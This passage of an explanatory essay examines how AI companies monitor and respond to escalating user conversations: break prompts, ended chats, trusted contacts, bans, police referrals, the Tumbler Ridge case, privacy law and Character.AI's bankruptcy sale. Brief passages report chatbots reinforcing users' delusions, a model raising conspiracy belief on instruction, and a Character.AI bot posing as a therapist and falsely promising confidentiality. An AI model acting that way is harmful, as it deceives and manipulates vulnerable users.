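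A more direct method produced stronger results in experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not risen again two months later.

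These experiments provide weaker evidence about delusional spirals. Most participants still leaned toward their theory afterwards. They had also signed up for a study, and many of their theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, have well-documented rebuttals. No one has written a rebuttal for a personal claim, such as a woman's claim that a certain van is following her. The model also had no history with the participants, whereas an assistant in a spiral would have to argue against weeks of its own replies.

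Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could lower it, depending on its instructions (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026).

### Breaks, new conversations and closed chats

ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A simple timer would have flagged Brooks, who averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks, but it would also have flagged many programmers who use ChatGPT for long hours. OpenAI gives no evidence that people take the suggested breaks or that their beliefs change when they do, though a break would at least give someone who has stopped sleeping a chance to sleep.

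The reason for starting a new conversation is clearer, and Adler has recommended that companies encourage it. An assistant that has already agreed with a user is more likely to agree again, and a new chat without memory removes that earlier agreement from the context. But the user can repeat the belief in the new chat. Brooks got a sceptical answer from Gemini only after he worded his question neutrally, so an assistant that suggests a new conversation should probably also suggest neutral wording.

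According to Bot Mutiny's report on OpenAI's post of 30 October 2026, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company said these safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks, but gave no evidence that ending a chat calms users.

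Ending the chat could also make things worse. In The Express Tribune (2026), a developer of a tool that would direct people with extremist tendencies to support warned that governments could increase the danger by pressuring platforms to cut off users in distress. He said these users often type things they would be too embarrassed to tell a person. The article also describes a 2025 study in which sympathisers of militant groups moved to less regulated services, such as Telegram, after moderation became stricter. Ending the chat does stop the assistant from feeding the user's fixation, which helps if its replies were part of the problem. If they weren't, the user may only lose a source of advice to get help.

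### Telling someone the user chose

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out on 7 May 2026, lets an adult name one other adult whom the company may alert. It works in these steps:

1. The user names a friend, relative or carer, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways to start that conversation.
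3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the case. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief email, text message or app notification.

The notification says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It contains no chat details. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw.

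Warning the user first gives someone who was writing fiction a chance to explain, and someone in trouble a chance to reach the contact before OpenAI does. It may also lead a frightened user to stop typing. The evidence for the feature is indirect. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but this doesn't show that an automated notice has the same benefit. Some contacts may not know what to do, although the notice links to advice.

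The feature covers self-harm cases, which OpenAI chose not to refer to the police in order to protect users' privacy, according to an August 2025 policy quoted by Mother Jones. For teenagers, a separate system can alert parents with linked accounts to acute distress. Since July 2026, it also alerts these parents if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

Trusted Contact doesn't cover delusions or threats to others, so it would not have alerted Brooks's brother during the three weeks. Extending it to delusions would create a problem, because people with persecutory beliefs often come to suspect those closest to them. A man who thinks his sister is poisoning him could remove her as his contact, or take a notice to her as proof that ChatGPT is part of the plot. A company could partly address this by asking users in advance which concerns it may share.

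### Human review and bans

In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it uses classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools to flag accounts. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged text, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, act on a breach of the rules or pass it on for a deeper investigation with structured risk criteria.

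Reviewers can catch when a classifier has misread a joke or a story, but they usually know nothing about the user beyond what the account contains. Threat assessment teams, whose members have training in mental health and policing, also gather observations from relatives, teachers and colleagues.

Some conversations may never reach a reviewer. Mother Jones reports that more than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans, whose terms mostly keep OpenAI from seeing their chats. A threat assessment specialist told the magazine that most of his half-dozen recent cases involving chatbots concerned workplace violence. He didn't say how many of those cases involved business accounts.

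If reviewers find a serious breach, OpenAI bans the account and tries to find the user's other accounts and block new ones. Users can appeal. A ban keeps the user from planning an attack through that account, but a determined user can open another or switch to a different chatbot. Another threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often work around bans. In one recent case, a person evaded a ban, used a chatbot to write threats quickly and sent them to victims from at least ten email accounts.

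A ban can also leave a monitor without the evidence it depends on. If the user returns under a new identity, the history that made a message alarming stays with the old account, and any running total restarts from zero.

### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the shooting, lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Police and doctors knew of serious problems well before OpenAI did. Mother Jones reports that she had left school several years earlier, had a history of suicidal thoughts and looked at a lot of violent material online. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. The law professor Robert Diab writes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that hospitals had admitted her against her will more than once. Police had also taken guns from the household and later returned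 them to their lawful owner, but she did not use those guns in the attack.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user's ChatGPT account. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, a lawsuit by a victim's parent alleges that the user treated ChatGPT as a "pseudo-therapist" and described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and disagreed about what to do. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, writes that some of them saw a potential for real violence and urged the company to alert the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold for a referral, so OpenAI banned the account but told no one outside the company.

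She opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching people who return after a ban for violent activity, but it missed her.

On 10 February 2026 she killed two members of her family at home, then five children and an educator at the town's secondary school, and then herself. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company found the second account only after the police released her name. OpenAI gave the account to the police.

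The letter says that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". British Columbia disputes how the company reached its decision. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September, the province alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these claims. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses have filed 30 more lawsuits, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blames OpenAI for them because it left mediation. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia.

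Detection worked in June 2025, and the dispute is about the threshold for action. The software flagged the account, people read it, and some of them were worried enough to want the police involved. A more accurate classifier would have led to the same discussion. Better detection might have mattered later, with her second account, but nobody outside the investigation knows what she used it for.

It is much less clear whether a call would have prevented the shooting. The province argues in its lawsuit that one could have. On its own, a report about violent scenarios might have led to another visit to a family the police already knew. But the police had facts that OpenAI lacked, including the hospital admissions and the guns, and the chats might have made those facts look more urgent. The attack also came more than seven months after the ban, so any response would have needed a lasting effect.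 The chat logs would help settle this question, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the province, and the public has seen none of them.

### Imminent and credible

OpenAI has kept the key words in its referral criteria but loosened what reviewers need to find. Its August 2025 policy allowed a referral for an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The April 2026 version requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. O'Leary's letter explains that a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a time, and that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

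O'Leary wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company found it today. At the time, the attack was more than seven months away, and the company had found no imminent planning. If the criteria now cover such an account, "imminent" can't require evidence that an attack is only days away. The company should probably say so, because users and police can't infer it from the policy's wording.

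The letter says OpenAI began revising the criteria "several months ago", which would mean before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the date. If the change came in September 2025, for example, OpenAI would have had five months before the shooting to recheck the accounts it had already banned. According to Diab, OpenAI agreed after the shooting to review past cases under the new criteria. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and regular checks of its automated thresholds.

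### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every 4.5 million of its about 900 million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the number is of little use for judging whether the new criteria work, because OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or result.

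OpenAI wrote that the referrals are helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about cyberstalking in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police there say that he spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his son, who is eight, and about attacking officers. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. If those dates are right, he was arrested around 20 June, so the referral can't be one of the 200 or more from the third quarter.

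The farmer's lawyer denies the accusations and says that OpenAI handed over only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators can't tell whether the man raised the plan himself, whether the assistant led him toward it, or whether he was writing a story with it. A referral should include both sides of the conversation for the same reason that a monitor needs labels for both.

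Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and told the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a serious crime in Florida. The sheriff said she admitted to using Claude like a "diary".

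Her arrest shows that a company can bring a private chat to the attention of local police. Even a conviction wouldn't establish whether she would have attacked anyone, because the charge is about what she wrote.

### Arguments over the threshold

Supporters of a lower threshold argue that missing an attacker is worse than making a wrongful report, because a missed attacker can kill many people. A US law enforcement specialist told Mother Jones that organisations often decide not to report because they fear being wrong, and then have to explain after a killing why they didn't report a concern they had documented. Eby told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", and he wants a national minimum. CIPPIC adds that companies face no public accountability when they judge wrongly. Anat Lior argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026) that AI firms should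 have a legal duty to protect or warn, by analogy with a California ruling on therapists whose patients threaten someone.

Diab accepts that doctors and banks must report certain suspicions, but argues that AI companies are in a different position. Banks look for suspicious transactions, whereas AI companies would have to predict violence from fragments of text, among huge numbers of crime stories, games and angry outbursts. A legal duty to report would also encourage AI companies to protect themselves by reporting anything ambiguous, and the police would have to sort through the reports.

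The burden on the police looks manageable at current numbers, at least if referrals increase only moderately. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year worldwide. Ten times as many would still be fewer than the 10,293 that Britain's Prevent programme received in a year. But fear of lawsuits could increase referrals far more than tenfold, and most of the extra ones would probably be false alarms. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, and that the police have also mishandled valid reports. He still thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage harm.

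Another objection is that vulnerable people will stop confiding in the assistant. According to The Tyee (2026), nobody has studied this effect. The woman who treated Claude as a diary apparently didn't know that employees could read what she wrote, and others who hear about her case may become more careful. If people with violent thoughts hide them, a lower threshold could reduce recall. This would be hard to notice, because referrals could still rise even if the most worrying users stopped disclosing their thoughts.

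More false alarms would be tolerable if a referral led to a phone call from someone trained in threat assessment instead of armed officers at the door. The Tyee (2026) has therefore proposed an independent body of such specialists to receive reports from AI companies and decide whether to involve the police. Diab sees some merit in this but objects that the body would still work from fragments of conversation. That objection is weaker if the body can ask the police and health services what they already know, which in Tumbler Ridge was a great deal.

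### Help below the level of imminent danger

Many people on an escalating trajectory are far from carrying out an attack. Dukić and colleagues at ISD divide radicalization in chatbot conversations into priming, reinforcement and behavioural escalation. Police referral criteria apply mostly to behavioural escalation, when someone is moving toward action. Before then, the user has little support besides the assistant's replies and perhaps a crisis line.

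ISD argues for offering help at this earlier point. An ISD contributor, writing about school violence in Canada, said that "no single system owns the problem", which falls between counterterrorism, policing, mental health, education and online safety. The contributor proposes teams that combine these fields, clearer routes for referrals and earlier help for young people who show signs of escalation. Prevent is one attempt at such a system, though its referrals still go through the police.

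The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* proposes a framework under which AI companies would refer users to police only when a human reviewer finds a threat credible, specific and imminent. Below that level, companies would use their own judgement and could direct people in crisis to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. They would have to publish a policy on escalating violence and follow it, but would have no general duty to monitor. Requiring a specific threat is stricter than OpenAI's current criteria, which do not require a user to mention a target, a weapon or a time. The Tumbler Ridge account might therefore have fallen below the framework's threshold for police referral, so the framework's success would depend on how good the other help was.

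There is little evidence so far about the help offered after an alarm. GNET describes early research on using chatbots to connect people at risk of extremism with offline support. A tool described in The Express Tribune would refer users to both human and chatbot support, but its developers had not yet decided how to follow up or whether to alert the authorities. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that Windeler and Rice are developing for chatbots' replies in such conversations. The benchmark could measure whether an assistant suggests help, but not whether the user accepts it.

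### Missing outcome figures

OpenAI can count its reports precisely when it chooses to. OpenAI's *Trust &amp; transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026. For the responses to escalating conversations, it does not appear to have published:

- how many flagged conversations its reviewers read, and how many they dismiss
- how many users have named a trusted contact, how many notices it has sent and what the contacts did
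- how many chats it has ended and how many accounts it has paused or banned for violence
- how many banned users come back
- how many referrals led to an arrest, to treatment or to nothing, and whether anyone came to harm as a result

Anthropic does not appear to have published such figures either. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may fill some of the gaps, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular measures.

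The number of arrests alone would be a poor measure of success, because it would reward a company for referring people who write shocking things and are easy to charge. It would also miss cases in which a relative or doctor stepped in and nobody committed a crime.

Companies could test the milder responses. For example, OpenAI could randomly vary when ChatGPT suggests a break and compare how long people keep talking, how certain they sound a week later and how often they mention other people. Withholding police referrals at random would be unethical, but with help from the police, companies could find out what later happened to people whose cases fell just below the threshold for referral, as Van Rootselaar's did in June 2025.

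## What monitoring does to privacy

A monitor for escalating trajectories has to keep a user's earlier messages, or something derived from them, and link conversations that the user began separately. A safety check that reads only one message can discard it as soon as the check is done. The monitor also has to draw conclusions about the user's state of mind, such as whether they are growing more certain that someone is watching them.

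### What ordinary talk gives away

People reveal personal details in their writing without meaning to. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In the paper's example, a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" points to Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

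Health can also be inferred, though less easily. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) compared the posts and hospital records of 683 consenting patients. Using only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, their model separated depressed patients from the others with an AUC of 0.69. That is too weak to diagnose anyone, but a wrong guess in someone's file can still harm them.

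A company could decide never to infer a user's income, but it can't monitor for escalating beliefs without inferring sensitive traits. The label "possible signs of psychosis" is a statement about health, and a label for extremism is usually one about politics or religion. Exempting a belief also requires an inference. Moore and colleagues' codebook excludes common religious beliefs from delusional thinking, so the labelling model has to classify a belief as religious before it can exclude it.

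### One user's file

Suppose a user, Nadia, talks to an assistant whose monitor combines the methods described so far. On Monday she asks for a filling meal to eat before dawn. On Wednesday she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with lithium. Ten days later, in a new conversation, she writes that her manager is having her followed.

A single-message check on the last message would not include the other two. The trajectory monitor links all three, and together they suggest that Nadia is fasting for religious reasons, has bipolar disorder and may be getting ill.

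| Step | What the company creates or opens | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A label for each message, with a short reason that quotes her | Normally only the labelling model |
| Storage | Her labels, a running total and a summary, all tied to her account | Engineers with access to the database, and a court that orders the company to produce it |
| Review | The flagged message, the conversation around it and the earlier pattern | Reviewers, who may be contractors |
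| Notice to a contact | A request to check in on her | Her sister, who learns of a concern but not what Nadia wrote |
| Police referral | Her name and the relevant messages | Police, then perhaps prosecutors, a court and the press |

The labelling step already creates something Nadia didn't write, a set of short judgments about her. Deleting the conversation would not necessarily delete them.

Protecting Nadia's privacy from the reviewer is harder, because the question about lithium is probably what she would least want a stranger to read, and it also makes her claim about the manager more worrying. Hiding it would protect her privacy but make the reviewer's decision worse. Her manager may really be having her followed, in which case the file contains a false suspicion of psychosis, supported by a fact about her medication.

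The company can delete its own copy whenever it likes, but it can't recall what it has sent to the police.

### Samaritans Radar

Two suicide detectors, both older than ChatGPT, show how people and regulators react to this kind of monitoring. Samaritans, a British charity best known for its helpline, launched Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up, and the app scanned the tweets of every account that person followed. According to Civil Society's *Samaritans pulls controversial Twitter Radar app*, it emailed the subscriber any tweet with a phrase that suggested distress, along with advice on how to respond. Samaritans described the app as an "online safety net" for calls for help that friends might otherwise miss.

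The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to be monitored. Campaigners wrote in the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar* that the app was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts by 30 October, a day after the launch. Subscribers didn't have to be friends with the people they monitored, so a bully could sign up and receive an email whenever their target seemed most vulnerable.

Samaritans' legal defence was that the tweets were already public and that it was neither "data controller" nor "data processor", the two roles that carry duties under data protection law. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014) quotes and disputes this defence. Samaritans also told the regulator that the app was not aimed at people with possible mental health issues. In a reply reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), the regulator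 pointed out that the app's stated purpose was to detect people who might be suicidal. The regulator concluded that the app had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act.

Samaritans had already suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and it later closed the app permanently and deleted the data, according to Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*.

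People objected to Radar mostly because of who got the alert, and OpenAI's Trusted Contact avoids that problem by letting users choose the person. But a conversation monitor is more intrusive than Radar in another way. Radar scanned public tweets, and the people who wrote them at least knew that strangers could read them.

### Facebook's suicide detection

Facebook's system lasted much longer. In 2017 the company began using machine learning to score posts and live videos for suicide risk, based partly on friends' comments such as "Are you OK?" Employees reviewed high-scoring posts and videos and could send the user information about help or call emergency services. In late 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the system had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

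Facebook did not publish the system's precision or recall, so nobody outside the company could tell how many of the 3,500 had been in danger. That total does not separate rescues from false alarms, such as a police visit to someone who was quoting a song. Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019 that Facebook was in effect doing public health research without the ethical oversight that medical researchers must accept.

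The company left the European Union out from the start because of the EU's privacy rules. In November 2020 Instagram, which Facebook owns, introduced a reduced version there that could automatically hide or remove posts about self-harm but could not pass a user's case to human reviewers who might call for help.

### Whether people stop asking

Privacy advocates often argue that people who know they are being monitored will stop looking for information or help. The best evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) found that people searched Google less for terms they thought could get them into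 trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, they searched less for merely embarrassing or personal terms too.

Both studies rely on timing, so other news from the same months could explain part of the drop. They also measure curiosity more than need, and someone who skips an article about car bombs may still ask for help with thoughts of suicide.

An older experiment on medical confidentiality is closer to the situation of a chatbot user. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played 562 California high school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The students then said whether they would go back to such a doctor:

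| What the doctor said | Would return |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Completely confidential | 72% |

An AI company that refers some users to the police can honestly promise only confidentiality with exceptions. Among teenage students asked to imagine a doctor's visit, that promise put off one in ten compared with complete confidentiality. But the students trusted a doctor who explained the exceptions more than one who said nothing about confidentiality, which is a good argument for telling users plainly when employees may read their chats. The visits were imaginary, though, and a person who is already paranoid may hear only the exceptions.

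No one appears to have run such a test with an assistant. ChatGPT's user base kept growing after OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, but this growth doesn't show whether the people most at risk became more guarded.

### Limits on inference and disclosure

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this covers data that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. In that case, the name of a person's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. Nadia's question about lithium would presumably be covered too.

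The exceptions don't fit a conversation monitor well. One allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which is hard to claim about a user who is typing fluently. Another covers data that people have clearly made public, which excludes private chats. National legislation could provide a basis, but without it a company's safest option is explicit consent.

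Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A gentler reply probably isn't significant enough, but a ban or a referral could be. Adding a human reviewer avoids the restriction only if the reviewer really makes the decision. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be the restricted decision if others rely heavily on it. A reviewer who approves nearly every flag might therefore not be enough to comply.

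However, Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

US law has no general equivalent of Article 9, and its medical privacy rules mostly bind health providers and insurers, so they would not cover what Nadia tells a consumer chatbot. The main limit on disclosure is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from voluntarily handing over the contents. One exception lets a company give them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay".

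If the act applies to chatbots, which is unsettled, that wording fits an attack planned for Thursday much better than a slow drift toward violence. A company with looser referral criteria may find it harder to rely on the exception. The exception also covers only government agencies, so a company would usually need the user's consent to send the contents of a chat to a relative.

### Duties to detect

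California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses them. From July 2027, the companies must report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and respond with a similar referral.

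To comply with either law, a company must examine what users write. But both laws are about what a user expresses, so checking each message might be enough. Neither law requires the company to build up a history or notify the police.

Canada's government responded to Tumbler Ridge with a broader bill, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. In early December, a parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on the bill, and MediaPolicy.ca expected changes (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). As introduced, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person responds.

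The bill would not require companies to report anyone to the police. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when they should. Companies would have to disclose their own criteria for notifying the police, "if any", along with how many notifications they made and which agencies received them.

Canada's Bill C-34 protects privacy less for chatbots than it first appears to. Under one section, companies need not search proactively for harmful content, but they can't interrupt a user who expresses suicidal thoughts unless they check what users write. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the bill excludes private messaging to protect privacy, but that exclusion covers social media and other online services and does not mention chatbots. The duties would therefore cover a threat typed to an assistant but not the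 same threat sent privately to a friend. Companies would also have to keep whatever records are needed to check their compliance, which could encourage them to store more data.

The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that a "crisis intervention service" could include the police. The bill doesn't define the term, but it is narrower than the warning suggests, because it requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service and doesn't mention forwarding the chat.

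### Transparency or police reporting

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued against mandatory reporting soon after the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he distinguishes rules about what a chatbot tells people from rules that make a company monitor what people tell the chatbot. He writes that users could face police investigations over private conversations if the threshold for reporting is too low. The reasoning for mandatory reporting would also apply beyond chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and documents stored online.

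He was more troubled that a minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to learn the company's policy. He wanted companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the number of disclosures they make to the police each year. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

The ministers took a harder line, though they were not replying to Geist. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said after the meeting that OpenAI had not presented "substantial new safety protocols". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would step in if the company didn't make changes.

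The bill ended up close to Geist's position. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, notes that the government resisted pressure for mandatory reporting and left the question to a review after five years. Marc Miller, the culture minister, defended the bill before the committee by pointing to Tumbler Ridge and calling its requirements for platforms a "minimum basic standard". Geist still has objections, and in his evidence to the committee, published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to later rules.

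Geist is right that disclosure should come first, if only because nobody can set a sensible legal threshold without knowing how current thresholds perform. But publishing OpenAI's criteria in 2025 would not by itself have changed its decision about the Tumbler Ridge account. A count of notifications also leaves out cases a company considered and dropped, and the words "if any" would let a company comply by saying it has no criteria.

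A reporting duty would also raise a constitutional question. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights, lists the protection against unreasonable search among the rights affected. That protection limits the state, so it probably doesn't apply when a company chooses to scan chats. If a law required companies to scan and report, it would be less clear whether the protection applied.

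### The sale of Character.AI

Chats that a user entrusts to one company may later belong to another. Character.AI, the companion chatbot service, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that the assets included the chat logs, internet addresses, locations and "risk scores" of about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors.

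The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and 39 states tried to slow Character.AI's sale by asking the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. Forty-two attorneys general objected that it had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

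Some users may have relied on a chatbot's promise of confidentiality. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a Character.AI bot that posed as a therapist and told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for less than three weeks, won the bidding for the platform. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The price was just over $32 million, or about $1.70 for each adult's account even if the brand, the app and the AI models were worth nothing.

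Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that the new owner will keep running the service, that chat histories will move with it so people can keep using them, and that no data from under-18 accounts will transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

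The distinction is fair, and many users would be upset to lose their chats. But the exclusion can protect only minors the company has identified, and adults' chats go to a new owner they didn't choose. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares the case with 23andMe, a genetic testing company that also went bankrupt while holding intimate data. A monitor would add to the data being sold. If Nadia's assistant had been part of the sale, the buyer would have received her question about lithium and a score for how delusional she seemed.

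### Designs that collect less

The most private approach is to study users only in groups. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, has a model summarize each conversation without identifying details, groups similar summaries, and writes a description of each group. It discards groups with too few people, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Analysts can see what people use Claude for without reading their chats.

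A company could use a tool like this to learn that conversations about secret codes doubled after an update, but not which users needed help. The minimum group size also excludes rare cases. If the minimum were 1,000 users, a group of 20 people with the same unusual delusion would not appear. Anthropic has used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam, but acting on that requires linking the groups back to the accounts, which removes part of the privacy protection.

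To help individuals, a monitor needs a record of each one, but that record can be a single number. The cumulative sum described earlier depends only on its previous value and the newest label, so a company could delete each message from the monitor after labelling it. Someone who broke into that database wouldn't learn about Nadia's medication or her fasting, though the number would still be sensitive, since a high one suggests illness. Deleting the messages would also leave a reviewer with nothing to read when the alarm went off, so they couldn't discover, for example, that the user was a novelist. The company also couldn't correct old labels after improving its codebook or explain its decision to a user who appealed.

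Deleting text after a fixed period is a compromise. With a 30-day limit, a reviewer could have seen all three weeks of Brooks's spiral, but not all of the Pirkkala attacker's months of preparation. OpenAI also couldn't have re-examined the Tumbler Ridge account under looser criteria if it had deleted the chats a month after the ban. A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, as evidence in *The New York Times*'s copyright case. The order applied for more than four months.

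A small model on the user's phone or computer could label the messages and send nothing to the company until it raises an alarm. This protects privacy much more if the assistant also runs on the device. If the assistant runs on the company's servers, every message goes there anyway, and only the labels stay on the device. When both run on the device, the company loses the comparison with other users that it needs to measure false positives, and it has to rely on a smaller, less accurate labelling model. A user who controls the device can also switch the monitor off.

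Requiring consent would solve most of the legal problem in Europe and much of the moral problem everywhere, but it would greatly reduce the number of people covered. If 10 percent of users opted in and they were as likely as everyone else to be at risk, a monitor with 80 percent recall would catch 8 percent of all cases. People planning violence would hardly ever sign up. Opting in makes more sense for someone like Nadia, who may know from an earlier episode how her illness begins. While she is well, she could decide which signs the assistant should watch for, how long it should keep a record of them, and whether it should tell her sister.
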